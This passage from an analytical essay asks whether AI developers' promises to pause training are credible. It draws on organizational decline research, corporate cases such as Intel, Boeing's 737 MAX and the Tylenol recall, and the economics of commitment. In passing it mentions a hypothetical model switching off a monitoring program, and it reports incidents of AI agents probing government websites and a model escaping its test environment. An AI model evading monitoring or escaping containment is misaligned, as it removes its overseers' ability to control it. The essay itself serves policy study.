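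Research on individuals is also mixed. Silston, Ochsner and Aly (2023), in *Threat impairs flexible use of a cognitive map*, found that threat made people less flexible in using their mental picture of how an environment fits together. In Laycock's thesis experiments, however, people under threat performed worse without being rigid. They were less likely to persist with a given choice and responded more to short-term rewards.

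Evidence from company research departments is closer to the case of AI. In *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, Asija and Ringov used a quasi-natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control assign firms to different conditions. They found that the threat of losing knowledge can make a firm's research and development less dynamic, though some firms remained adaptable. Threat rigidity therefore seems to depend on the organization and the threat.

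### One laboratory with two threats

Suppose an AI laboratory has promised to pause training if it can't control its models. It then learns that its newest model switched off a monitoring program during a test, and that a rival has released a model with better scores. Predictions about how it will respond depend on which piece of news its leaders treat as the threat.

| Account | If the threat is the model's behavior | If the threat is the rival |
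| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat rigidity | A few senior people take over and apply the usual fix, such as more training | A few senior people take over and train a bigger model, as they did last time |
| Prospect theory and the behavioral theory | Leaders look for new safeguards, but may gamble on carrying on to avoid the cost of a pause | Leaders try unproven methods, shorten testing or release early |
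| March and Shapira | Leaders avoid risk if they fear ruin, and accept more risk if they see only a missed target | Leaders take risks to catch up, unless they fear that falling behind will ruin them |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues' distinction | A loss of control leads to established procedures | A loss of customers and income leads to bolder action |

If the leaders worry about the rival, the theories agree on little except that the laboratory will keep going. It may train a bigger model by the old method or try a risky new one, but neither prediction favors a pause. Because the rival is an outside threat that the staff probably think they can beat, they are likely to rally behind their leaders. An engineer who keeps bringing up the monitoring program may then seem disloyal.

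A rival's lead may affect an AI laboratory more than it would a shipbuilder. Audia and Greve found that a shipbuilder's performance relative to other shipbuilders had no detectable effect on its expansion. Greve had earlier found strong effects of such comparisons among radio broadcasters, whose businesses are more alike. AI developers are easy to compare because they publish scores on many of the same tests.

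Suppose a company's leaders are worried about an AI model. A pause would certainly cost $200 million, while carrying on has an even chance of costing nothing or $500 million. Carrying on costs $250 million on average, so the pause is cheaper. Prospect theory nevertheless suggests that many people would carry on, because doing so offers a chance of losing nothing. When a disaster is very unlikely, the prediction can reverse and favor the pause, because people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. The same tendency helps explain why they buy insurance.

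Threat rigidity could even help a laboratory to pause, if pausing were already familiar. A laboratory that had practiced stopping a training run, and had named a person to do it, might fall back on that routine under pressure. Most laboratories, however, have had far more practice at training models than at stopping. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (Plotnick and Turoff, 2009) recommends methods from crew resource management, which teaches flight crews to share information and question a captain's mistakes.

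The staff may also blame the laboratory, since it built the model. If they do, threat rigidity theory predicts more dissent and weaker leadership. People who want a pause would find it easier to speak up, but their leaders might have less authority to impose one.

Leaders who can't decide which threat is greater may respond to both. George and colleagues' argument suggests that the leaders of an AI laboratory might announce a safety review and also speed up the next training run. The review could be sincere, and the laboratory could truthfully say it was taking the incident seriously. An outsider would have to check whether the chips were still running to find out whether the laboratory had paused.

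## How and when organizations shrink on purpose

Organizations do shrink on purpose, even though their managers often see trouble late and then fall back on what they already know. Companies sell factories and drop products, and a few charities have closed on a schedule they set years earlier. An AI developer's promise to pause looks more like those charities' plans than like an emergency sale, because the developer makes it before trouble arrives. Most of the research, though, is about companies that made cuts when they were already in difficulty.

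### What retrenchment is

Retrenchment means deliberate cuts in costs, assets or activities, usually to stabilize an organization. Morrow, Johnson and Busenitz (2004) distinguish cost retrenchment from asset retrenchment in *The Effects of Cost and Asset Retrenchment on Firm Performance*. If a chain of ten bakeries is losing money, for example, the owner could retrench costs by canceling the radio advertisements or retrench assets by selling two of the shops.

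*Corporate Decline and Turnarounds in Times of Digitalization* (Barker, Luger and colleagues, 2022) defines a turnaround as a recovery from a decline that threatened the company's survival. If the bakery chain sells two shops and still goes bankrupt, it has retrenched without turning around. An exit means leaving a line of business completely, as when the chain stops making wedding cakes, and a prosperous company can do that too. Early cuts don't always show which of these an owner intends. Kathryn Harrigan, who studied declining industries in the 1980s, distinguished owners who shrink a business selectively to stay in it from owners who "milk" it for cash until they leave.

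Layoffs are one way to retrench, but they don't always shrink a company, which can lay off bakers and hire the same number of delivery drivers. *Short-term pain for long-term gain* (2024) pooled 905 estimates of how layoffs relate to financial performance and found little long-term gain. That doesn't prove the layoffs were a mistake, because many of the companies were already in trouble and nobody can observe how they would have done without the layoffs.

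### Does cutting back cause recovery?

Robbins and Pearce (1992), in *Turnaround*, studied 32 American textile companies and argued that retrenchment is the first stage of a successful recovery. In their model, managers cut costs and assets until the company is stable, then choose whether to run the smaller company more efficiently or try new products and markets. The bakery chain would sell its two shops, pay off its overdraft, and only then decide whether to start supplying cafes.

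Barker and Mone (1994), in *Retrenchment*, reexamined the same 32 companies and found little evidence that retrenchment was an essential part of recovery. They suggested that it might instead be a consequence of steep decline. A company that is losing money fast has to cut, whether or not it later recovers. If the companies in the steepest decline cut the most and also have the most room to improve, cutting would look effective even if it did nothing.

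Part of the disagreement was about measurement. Many studies of retrenchment had judged success by the change in a company's return on investment, and Barker and Mone objected that a company can improve a great deal and still be doing badly. Suppose one company's return rises from −20 percent to −5 percent after deep cuts, while another's rises from 4 percent to 8 percent without any cuts. The first company has improved by 11 points more than the second, but it is still losing money.

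Pearce and Robbins replied in *Retrenchment remains the foundation of business turnaround* (1994). They accused Barker and Mone of misrepresenting the study, choosing unusual definitions and ignoring the circumstances of each company. They also maintained that the new results supported their two stages. The sample had only 32 companies from one industry, so a few decisions about how to classify them could plausibly change the answer.

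Morrow and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 412 American manufacturers whose performance had declined between 1980 and 1995. They compared each company's return on investment with its industry's average.

| Type of industry | Companies | Cutting costs | Cutting assets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growing | 61 | No clear effect | Better returns |
| Mature | 253 | Better returns | Better returns |
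| Declining | 98 | Better returns | Worse returns |

The researchers attributed the results in the last column to the resale market. In a growing industry, other companies want the machinery and will pay well for it. In a declining one, the seller may have to accept less than the machinery would have earned if kept in use. The study doesn't show whether cutting is better than not cutting, because every company in the sample had announced cuts of some kind.

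Later reviewers have mostly moved away from the idea of two separate stages. Arogyaswamy, Barker and Yasai‐Ardekani (1995), in *Firm Turnarounds*, kept two kinds of response but replaced retrenchment with a broader category, actions that stem the decline, which can include winning back the support of lenders, suppliers and staff. A review of the following two decades of research, summarized in Social Science Space's *Organizational Decline and Turnaround* (2013), found that companies often take several kinds of action at once. Barker and colleagues describe cutting and strategic change as dependent on each other, since greater efficiency won't rescue a company that sells the wrong thing.

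They also complain that many studies count companies that were never in danger. A company whose return falls from 25 percent to 10 percent in two years can qualify as a turnaround candidate, even though most owners would be satisfied with 10 percent. Gribnitz, Pretorius and Le Roux (2025), in *Exploring the salience of fundamental moments in turnaround research*, found that published diagrams of the turnaround process often fail to define performance or give a timescale. The safest conclusion is that cuts can give a company time, and that its recovery depends on how managers use it. Similarly, a pause in AI training would provide time, and its benefit would depend on how people used it.

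### What comes before deliberate cuts

New leaders often make the cuts that their predecessors avoided, but the evidence on whether they do it better is mixed. Lohrke, Bedeian and Palmer (2004), in *The role of top management teams in formulating and implementing turnaround strategies*, cite one study in which successful companies had generally hired outsiders and another in which the existing managers did better. The results may differ because the companies faced different kinds of trouble. Long-serving managers coped well with recessions and other temporary slumps, while newer ones were more likely to move a company out of a product that customers no longer wanted.

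Lohrke and colleagues also describe two American railroads that declined after the Second World War. The managers of both at first blamed competition from trucks and too much regulation. Then a new chief executive at the Chicago and Northwestern turned to problems the railroad could fix, such as poor productivity and weak sales efforts. That railroad survived and the other, the Rock Island, failed. Two railroads are a small sample, but the case suggests that a newcomer can help by treating decline as something managers can make decisions about, when everyone else had treated it as bad luck.

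A new chief executive can still meet resistance from the managers who built the business. Tangpong, Lehmberg and Li compared six technology companies that recovered under a new chief executive with six that did not. According to Barker and colleagues, who summarize the study, the companies that recovered already had vacancies at the head of core functions such as operations and sales when the new chief executive arrived. The new chief executive could fill those posts without firing anyone.

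Lenders and owners can force managers to make a decision they would rather put off. A bank may refuse to renew a loan until the company sells something. Lohrke and colleagues point out that a pension fund with a large block of shares has a strong reason to press for changes, because it can't sell quickly without driving down the price. *Turnaround strategy*, an overview, reports that 30 percent of companies that had made sharp recoveries cited intervention by outside bodies as a trigger. The figure leaves out companies where outsiders intervened and nothing improved. Managers under this pressure may also work to protect their jobs, for instance by making the company harder to take over.

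Managers also copy one another. *Short-term pain for long-term gain* reports that in the 1980s layoffs were mainly a response to decline, but that in the 1990s they became an accepted practice even at healthy companies. When technology companies laid off more than 120,000 people in 2022 and 2023, the Stanford professor Jeffrey Pfeffer attributed the layoffs to "imitative behavior" rather than financial need. If companies imitate each other's cuts without needing to, they might also imitate a pause, though a company whose rival has paused could get ahead by continuing.

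Spare money can help a company shrink or avoid shrinking. With savings, the bakery chain can pay decent severance and wait for a fair price for its shops, or it can cover another year of losses. Barker and colleagues think that companies facing a big technological change will probably need some slack, because managers take time to give up old beliefs and often have to fail first.

Cutting is also easier when managers can see a better use for the people, money and machinery it will free, as Intel's managers could.

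### Intel leaves the memory business

Intel began by making memory chips. It pioneered the DRAM, the chip that holds the data a computer is working on, and in the 1970s it had more than 80 percent of the market, according to Rumelt's *Intel's Fall From Grace*. Japanese companies then learned to make better DRAMs more cheaply, and by 1984 Intel's share was 2 or 3 percent.

Robert Burgelman, a Stanford professor who studied Intel from the inside, argued in a 1994 paper that Intel had largely left the memory business before its leaders decided to leave it. Intel's rule was to give factory capacity to the products that earned the most from each wafer, the disc of silicon that a factory cuts into chips. Microprocessors, which carry out a computer's instructions, earned more than DRAMs, which are memory chips. Middle managers who followed the rule therefore gave microprocessors more and more capacity,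 and nobody had to propose giving up memory. In *Intraorganizational Ecology of Strategy Making and Organizational Adaptation*, Burgelman (1991) calls this kind of process internal selection, because projects compete for resources inside a company much as companies compete in a market.

Intel's leaders acted more deliberately than this account suggests. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019), a history that draws on the company's papers and on interviews, reports that when demand surged in 1983, the heads of production reserved Intel's own factories for its most advanced and profitable chips and paid Japanese companies to make the oldest ones. Gordon Moore, the chief executive, and Andrew Grove, the president, supported the decision.

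By 1984, DRAMs made up only 5 percent of Intel's sales and consistently lost money. That November, Lécuyer writes, Moore and Grove decided not to manufacture a new DRAM that their engineers had just developed, and stopped investing in the technology. A year later, they announced that Intel would stop supplying DRAMs.

Grove remembered a longer struggle. In a passage that SKMurphy (2022) quotes, he describes asking Moore in the middle of 1985, after almost a year of "aimless wandering", what a new chief executive would do. Moore replied at once, "He would get us out of memories." Grove then asked why the two of them shouldn't do it themselves. If both dates are right, they had stopped investing in the future of the memory business more than six months before they could say aloud that it had no future. Some of their staff had seen this sooner. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business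 (1996), the earliest hints came from managers returning from Japan, who felt that people there had derided them.

How Intel counted its costs also mattered. Rumelt points out that Grove charged DRAMs with a share of the company's general overhead, although in most years DRAM sales covered their direct costs. Some engineers wanted to build a modern $100 million plant for the new chip, and they might have got it under a different accounting rule.

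Intel was also more used to dropping products than most companies. Its strategy, Lécuyer explains, was to be first with a complex chip, charge a high price for it, and discontinue it once competitors had copied it and cut the price. Leaving DRAMs was a much bigger step, but a familiar kind, and threat rigidity theory would predict that a company in trouble falls back on what it knows.

Intel's exit from memory chips shows that an organization can give up what made it successful, but Intel didn't plan the exit in advance. Nobody there had written down in 1980 what market share would make the company leave. The rule that moved factory capacity away from memory was meant to raise profits, and the exit was a side effect. The engineers had microprocessors to work on, and by 1992 Intel was the largest chipmaker in the world. Factory workers fared worse, as Intel closed eight factories and laid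 off nearly 5,000 people in 1985 and 1986 to cut manufacturing costs.

### The March of Dimes after polio

An organization can also lose its reason to exist by succeeding. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. Its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes, asked ordinary Americans for small donations, and the money supported Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. In 1955 the results of a large trial showed that the vaccine worked. The foundation still had patients to care for, but it could expect far fewer in the future.

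The sociologist David Sills studied volunteers at the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis and published the results as *The Volunteers* in 1957. He thought the foundation would probably find another cause. It had a national network of chapters, experienced fundraisers, and volunteers who valued the work for more than its effect on polio. In 1958 it turned to birth defects, a change of the kind sociologists call goal succession. The foundation later took the name March of Dimes and still exists.

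The foundation had never promised to close, and its new work was worth doing, but reaching its goal did not make it stop. Its members still had a working organization, no instructions for what to do with it if they won, and many other diseases they could work on. A team of AI researchers with a paused training run and thousands of idle chips would be in a similar position, and could easily find another model to train.

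### Foundations that set a closing date

Some foundations have planned their own closure. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, told the trustees of his fund in 1928 to spend all its money within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, nine years before the deadline, after helping to build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the American South.

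John M. Olin, an American industrialist, wanted his foundation to spend all its money and close within a generation, partly because he feared that later trustees would give the money to causes he opposed. It closed in 2005, 23 years after he died. A plan like this binds people who might have good reasons to carry on, since closing a foundation means that trustees lose influence and staff lose their jobs.

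The board of Atlantic Philanthropies, which Chuck Feeney created with his fortune from duty-free shops, decided in 2002 to spend everything. This gave the foundation longer to prepare than most. It made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, after giving away about $8 billion. It offered employees incentives to stay until their work was finished and helped them prepare for other jobs. Some of its largest final grants paid for fellowship programs at universities and other institutions, so part of the work could continue without the foundation.

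Foundations that plan their own closure are in some ways easy cases. A foundation has no customers to disappoint and no rival that gains when it stops, and it already has the money for an orderly closure. The famous examples are also the ones that worked, because a foundation that quietly drops its closing date attracts less attention. The Gates Foundation has said it will close at the end of 2045, so its trustees still have almost two decades in which they could reverse the decision.

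Even so, the founders and boards settled the question early, while Intel's leaders had to argue about it as the company fell behind its competitors. The trustees knew their deadline, so they could match their spending to it. Atlantic's staff could look for other work before they needed it, so they had less reason to fight the closure. The March of Dimes had the money and people to manage an orderly ending, but no date or rule required one.

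A date is also hard to dispute. Even trustees who resent a 2005 deadline can't call it ambiguous, which is how Anthropic described its safety thresholds. An AI developer can't rely on a date, because it doesn't know when a model will become too dangerous to go on training. It needs a rule based on evidence, like Intel's capacity rule. But Intel's managers already calculated the figure that their rule depended on, and following the rule made the company richer. A pause rule would take capacity away from the work that a developer expects to earn the most.

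## Whether findings about declining organizations apply to growing AI companies

Most of the research on contraction concerns organizations that were short of money, while the leading AI developers are growing quickly. Anyone who uses that research to doubt a developer's promise to pause is relying on an argument like this:

1. To the people who must order it, a pause, scaling down or a withdrawal is a contraction.
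2. Organizations tend to plan contraction badly and begin it late.
3. The causes of that tendency are present in AI companies.
4. So a developer's own advance plan will tend to be thin, and the developer will tend to reinterpret it when it binds.

The conclusion describes a tendency, so a single developer that paused on time wouldn't refute it. But each of its premises is open to an obvious objection.

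### Whether a pause counts as a contraction

A pause can be short, and the company chooses it. When Intel left the memory business, it closed factories and laid off thousands of people, but a six-week delay in training doesn't have to put anyone out of work. Many of the reasons managers resist contraction, such as having to sell machinery at a loss, don't apply to a delay that short.

The strength of this objection depends on whether the pause has an end date. A leader who delays a training run until January can estimate the cost. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), OpenAI stopped training in September 2026 and gave a condition for resuming but no date. A leader who orders a pause like that can't tell the board whether it will last a week or a year.

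A contraction may even be harder to order when the company chooses it. Managers who lose sales in a recession can blame the recession, but if a rival overtakes a company during a pause, everyone knows who ordered the pause. The objection that findings about declining organizations don't apply to growing AI companies holds for short pauses with a fixed end, but not for open-ended pauses, scaling down, or withdrawing a product that customers are using.

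### Boeing keeps building the 737 MAX

Companies in financial trouble may shrink late because they can't afford to do anything else. If so, their behavior is weak evidence about how rich companies behave. Boeing was rich, with record revenue of $101.1 billion for 2018 (Boeing, 2019).

Boeing raised production of its 737 airliner from 47 to 52 a month in June 2018 and planned to reach 57 in 2019, according to *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (Pierson, 2019), testimony to a US House committee. Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, feared that tired workers doing jobs out of sequence were building hazards into the planes. He urged the head of the 737 program to shut down the line until they had caught up. By Pierson's account, the program head answered, "We can't do that. I can't do that." When Pierson said that the military had stopped operations over less, the program head replied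 that the military "isn't a profit-making organization".

A 737 MAX, the newest version of the plane, crashed that October, killing 189 people. Another crashed in March 2019, killing 157, and regulators around the world grounded the model. Early investigations suggested that faulty sensor readings had wrongly set off an anti-stall system, according to DW's *Boeing cuts 737 output after plane disasters* (2019). Boeing called any link between Pierson's concerns and the crashes "completely unfounded". Pierson's testimony is one participant's account of how a manager with a booming product responded to a request to stop. Because that link is disputed, the testimony doesn't establish that a shutdown would have saved anyone.

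The grounding kept airlines from flying the MAX, but Boeing could still build it.

| Date | 737s built per month | Boeing's plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2019, when regulators grounded the MAX | 52 | To increase production to 57 during 2019 |
| Mid-April 2019 | 42 | To keep everyone on the 737 teams employed |
| October 2019 | 42 | To reach 57 by late 2020 |
| January 2020 | None | To deliver stored aircraft first |

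*Statement from Boeing CEO Dennis Muilenburg* announced the April cut. In October, seven months into the grounding, Boeing still assumed that regulators would begin to approve the plane's return before the end of the year, and that output would then grow by more than a third. On December 16 Boeing announced that it would suspend production in January. It had about 400 aircraft in storage, more than nine months' output at 42 a month.

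Boeing had reasons to keep building the planes. It could sell the stored ones once regulators approved them, and its suppliers depended on steady orders. In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the suspension and a slow restart would add about $4 billion to production costs. Building the planes didn't endanger passengers, since no airline could fly them while they were grounded. Managers also knew they might have to stop. Muilenburg warned in October 2019 that more delay could force a "temporary shutdown", according to HeraldNet's *Boeing costs for 737 Max jump, profit falls short in 3Q*.

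Boeing's managers kept mistakenly expecting approval to come soon, much as managers of shrinking organizations expect their losses to be temporary. Having money may have prolonged the mistake, because Boeing could afford to keep building planes it couldn't deliver.

After a later in-flight blowout on another MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration capped production at 38 a month, according to Reuters' *Boeing denies drop in output after report of 737 setback*. In October 2025, Boeing and the agency agreed to raise production to 42 a month.

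### Johnson & Johnson recalls Tylenol

Johnson & Johnson was prospering too when it faced a safety problem in 1982. That September its chairman, James Burke, asked at a planning meeting what would happen if something went wrong with a brand like Tylenol, the company's very profitable painkiller. "Nobody could come up with anything," Burke recalled (Moore, 1982, *The fight to save Tylenol*). On September 30 the company learned that people near Chicago had died after taking Tylenol capsules containing cyanide, which killed seven people in all.

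Johnson & Johnson first recalled 93,000 bottles of Tylenol from one batch and then 171,000 from another, according to a Chicago Tribune investigation carried by Windy City Word. The Illinois attorney general asked Burke to pull all Tylenol from shelves, and Chicago's mayor banned its sale in the city over the company's objections. On October 5 the company recalled every Tylenol capsule in the country, 31 million bottles, at a cost of about $100 million.

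Accounts differ on how hard federal regulators pushed. Moore writes that Burke wanted a wide recall and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against haste, until an apparent copycat poisoning in California changed the agency's position. The Tribune reported that the FDA had been pressing for a nationwide recall of the strongest capsules. Either way, the company made a very large contraction in less than a week, without a plan.

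Johnson & Johnson was slower to withdraw Tylenol capsules permanently. Before the murders, the company had received nearly 300 complaints about tampering, mix-ups or contamination, and it already sold Tylenol to hospitals in packaging that would reveal tampering. Less than two months after the deaths, it brought the capsules back to consumers in sealed packaging. In February 1986, a woman died after taking a poisoned capsule from a sealed bottle. Burke at first declined to order a national recall, Pink Sheet reported, but the company then stopped selling the capsules. Burke said he wished the company had never brought them back.

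### What differed between the two companies

Johnson & Johnson's better culture, the popular explanation for its response to the cyanide poisonings, seems to be an incomplete one. The same company's wide recall of Tylenol and other medicines in 2010 came twenty months after the first reports of nausea, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *With Tylenol recall 2010, a corporate icon stumbles* (2010). The comparison isn't quite fair, because nausea is less alarming than cyanide.

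Johnson & Johnson depended less on Tylenol than Boeing did on commercial aircraft. Tylenol brought in about 7 percent of Johnson & Johnson's sales and 15 to 20 percent of its profits, while commercial aircraft accounted for 56 percent of Boeing's revenue in the first nine months of 2018. Burke told Moore that if Tylenol had been a separate company, "the decisions would have been much tougher". He had taken charge of the crisis himself, and found it hard to convince managers at McNeil, the subsidiary that made Tylenol, that the cost didn't matter. His taking control probably helped, because he had less at stake in the brand than they did, although researchers on threat rigidity worry about leaders who centralize control in a crisis. A developer that sells little except AI models is more like McNeil than like Johnson & Johnson.

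Johnson & Johnson also gave up less in the recall than it seemed to, because sales of Tylenol products had initially fallen by 80 percent and most of the remaining customers were frightened. Boeing, by contrast, still had orders for thousands of aircraft. An AI developer considering a pause will usually have eager customers as well.

The recall also did not require Johnson & Johnson to admit a mistake. In the company's surveys, 87 percent of Tylenol users understood that it was not responsible for the deaths. By contrast, Boeing had designed the MAX, and an AI developer has trained the model that misbehaves, so stopping can look like admitting fault.

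Finally, Johnson & Johnson knew what to fix and could do it in two months. Boeing was waiting for regulators whose timetable it did not control, and an AI developer may not know what would make its model safe.

Nobody can tell which difference mattered most by comparing only two companies that differed in so many ways. But a typical AI developer looks more like Boeing in all of these ways.

A study of many airlines is better evidence on whether profits make companies quicker to act. *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by the researchers, describes what airlines did after accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. Among airlines with above-average safety records, the less profitable ones increased their aircraft sales by 55 percent and the more profitable ones by 29 percent. The researchers' explanation was that a prosperous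 airline is better able to survive a scandal. Selling aircraft isn't always a contraction, since many of these airlines bought replacements, but it is costly and managers can easily put it off.

Most of the evidence concerns firms that are losing money, but profitable firms can act late too. How often they do is unknown, because researchers have mostly studied decline and turnaround, and the review that Social Science Space summarizes calls even that work "fragmented".

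### Whether AI companies share the causes

Growth is a poor reason to expect an AI company to stop on time. Managers of a growing company have little practice at shrinking it and have made many commitments that assume more growth. However, growth does remove the fear of imminent bankruptcy, which can tempt managers into a bad last gamble.

It is less clear how much spare capacity AI companies have. In September 2026, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A chip shortage could make a pause easier because the company has other uses for the chips it frees, as Intel had for its factories. When OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, it moved resources toward safety, according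 to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). But a shortage also means every extra week of safety testing takes chips from other work.

Peter Madsen, a professor at Brigham Young University, studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target, according to BYU's summary of the study. For every 10 percent that results differed from the target, in either direction, an accident became 7 percent less likely. Madsen suspected that people take risks to meet a goal when they are close to it, often without realizing it. If AI developers behave the same way, a promise to pause would be least reliable just before a release or when the company has nearly caught a rival. Madsen expected to find the pattern in other dangerous industries, but he tested only airlines.

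The best objection is that many people joined AI companies because they worried about AI, and they are unlikely to soften bad news on its way to the top. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many staff doubted their companies could ever safely release their strongest models. Siddiqui describes resignations and former researchers' public warnings in the period before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a pause with its rivals.

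It is hard to say how much the staff influenced OpenAI's decision to stop training later that month. Condon reported that the company stopped hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. It may have been responding to its employees, to the incidents or to the publicity.

Pierson's experience suggests a limit to what employees can do. His warnings reached the head of the 737 program, the company's general counsel and the board, but Boeing kept building planes. An AI researcher may have more influence than a factory manager, because rivals are eager to hire researchers. Even so, the objection succeeds mainly against the claim that leaders won't hear about the danger, and leaders could hear about it and still be unwilling to stop.

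### What follows for a developer's plan

The two cases support the prediction that plans will be thin. Boeing had said it would "continually evaluate our production plans" if the grounding lasted longer than expected. It didn't say how many months or how many stored aircraft would be too many, so nearly any decision would have fit the plan. Johnson & Johnson had only Burke's unanswered question.

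There is much less evidence that companies reinterpret a plan when it would constrain them. Boeing and Johnson & Johnson can't serve as examples, because neither had promised to stop under stated conditions. Experiments on escalation suggest that people who started a project interpret evidence as favoring it, which would make reinterpretation likely. On the other hand, some charitable foundations have closed by the dates they had set, though a date leaves little room for interpretation.

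The argument also depends on all three premises being true. Someone who thought each was 80 percent likely, and independent of the others, should think it only about 51 percent likely that all three are true. The conclusion could still be right for a different reason. For example, a developer's plan might be thin because nobody yet knows what to measure.

### What carries over to AI developers

The findings that apply most clearly to growing AI companies don't depend on a shortage of money. Managers expect trouble to pass, and the commitments they made while growing give them reasons to wait. Both happened at Boeing in the year after its record results, and nothing about AI companies seems likely to prevent them.

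Findings on threat rigidity and escalation of commitment are weak evidence about growing AI companies, because the results are mixed even for the people and companies that researchers have tested. Research on turnarounds is an even weaker guide, because researchers usually judge cuts by whether they restore profits, and a safety pause could succeed completely and still leave the company poorer.

Researchers have hardly studied companies that promise in advance to give up profitable work because it might harm outsiders. The cases of Boeing and Johnson & Johnson also don't show what a company does when the danger increases as it hesitates. Stored 737s did not become more dangerous while Boeing waited for approval, but a model may become more dangerous the longer its developer trains it.

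## What makes a promise to stop credible

A commitment is credible if its maker will still have reason to keep it when the incentives to break it grow. Sincerity at the time of the promise doesn't make it credible, because those incentives can change later. A company can see the danger clearly, stay calm, and still break its promise to pause because, by then, it would lose less by breaking the promise than by keeping it.

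### Why a good plan stops being the best one

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a government that doesn't want anyone to live on a flood plain. If people were sure that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses are up, the government will want to protect them. So they build there anyway, and the government then builds the levees.

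This problem is called time inconsistency. The plan that is best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. The government in the example keeps the same goals throughout and makes no mistake about the facts, and Kydland and Prescott insist that such policymakers are not "stupid or evil", or even shortsighted. But by the time the government decides about the levees, people have already chosen where to live, so the threat to leave them unprotected can no longer influence that choice.

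Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, but a government that canceled patents for this reason would soon have fewer inventions. Many decisions about taxes and monetary policy have the same structure, according to the background paper for Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the problem surprisingly arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict. An AI developer's interests do sometimes conflict with the public's, which gives the developer another reason to break its promise.

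### An invented example

Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to promise to pause if its next model crosses a danger threshold. The figures here are invented and in millions of dollars. The promise would win trust from customers, recruits and officials, which is worth 50 to the developer. There is a 10 percent chance that the model will cross the threshold, and a pause would then cost 300. In advance, the promise has an expected value of 50 − 0.1 × 300 = 20, so the developer makes it sincerely.

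Then the model crosses the threshold. The developer already has the 50, so it no longer affects the decision. Keeping the promise would cost 300. If the developer breaks it, there is a 60 percent chance that outsiders find out, which would cost 200 in lost business and goodwill. Breaking the promise therefore costs 0.6 × 200 = 120 on average, which is less than 300, so the developer carries on. If its rivals stopped too, it would lose less ground and the pause would cost only 80, so it would keep its promise.

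Outsiders can do the same arithmetic. If they expect the developer to carry on, they won't trust its promise, and it gains nothing by making one. A developer that could bind itself to stop would therefore be better off by 20. But one that could fool everybody would do even better, since a promise it meant to break would be worth 50 − 0.1 × 120 = 38, so a developer's eagerness to make promises is poor evidence that it will keep them.

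In symbols, let *B* be the gain in trust, *p* the chance that the condition is met, *C* the cost of keeping the promise, *q* the chance that a breach comes out, and *L* the loss if it does. A promise that the developer intends to keep is worth making if *B* > *pC*. Once the condition is met, the developer keeps it only if

*C* < *qL*

A promise is time-inconsistent when *C* lies between *qL* and *B*/*p*, which are 120 and 500 in the example. *B* doesn't appear in the condition for keeping the promise, so applause for the promise makes it more credible only if it also increases what the developer would lose by breaking it. The formula leaves out conscience. For leaders who would be ashamed to break their word, the penalty for doing so is higher than 120, though outsiders can't easily tell how much higher.

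### Three ways to bind oneself

One way to make a promise to stop credible is to attach a penalty to breaking it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that the limit is $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 by paying more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so $16,000 has become the buyer's actual limit.

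The AI developer could similarly post a bond, a sum that it would lose if outsiders discovered a breach. With a 60 percent chance of discovery, the bond would have to exceed 300. If an auditor raised that chance to 90 percent, a bond of about 134 would be enough. An auditor without a bond would not be enough, because even certain discovery costs the developer only 200.

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguished commitments that support an exchange from threats between rivals, and thought economists had neglected the commitments. Suppose a buyer wants a supplier to build machinery that is useless for any other customer, and the supplier fears the buyer will cancel. The buyer can reassure the supplier by handing over a hostage, now usually money or property, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. In the model in Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*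 (1985), the buyer also gains, because a supplier that doesn't fear cancellation charges less.

A hostage has to matter to the person who gives it. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how King Stephen of England took John Marshall's second son, William, to guarantee an agreement. John broke the agreement and prepared for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he had the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to kill William. The arrangement failed both because the father didn't value the hostage enough and because the king wouldn't carry out the penalty. Williamson worried about the opposite danger, that whoever holds a valuable hostage will contrive a breach to keep it.

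Another way to make a promise credible is to remove the option of breaking it. A bank vault with a time lock stays shut even if a robber threatens the manager. Schelling noted that some trucks carried signs saying the driver had no control over the lock and alarm. An AI developer would find it hard to give up the ability to train its next model, because it needs the same chips, code and staff to serve its customers.

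Finally, the promiser can give the decision to someone else. If a board of directors authorizes an agent to pay at most $16,000 for a house and can't meet again for months, the agent can't offer more. This works only if nobody can influence the person who has the power to change the decision. Schelling pointed out that if a buyer bets a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to call off the bet.

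In business, courts often make promises credible. Schelling remarked that a company's "right" to be sued is valuable to it, because nobody would lend to a borrower they couldn't sue. When a pause promise is made to the public, there is usually no obvious person who could sue to enforce it.

### Four weak points of a promise that its maker judges

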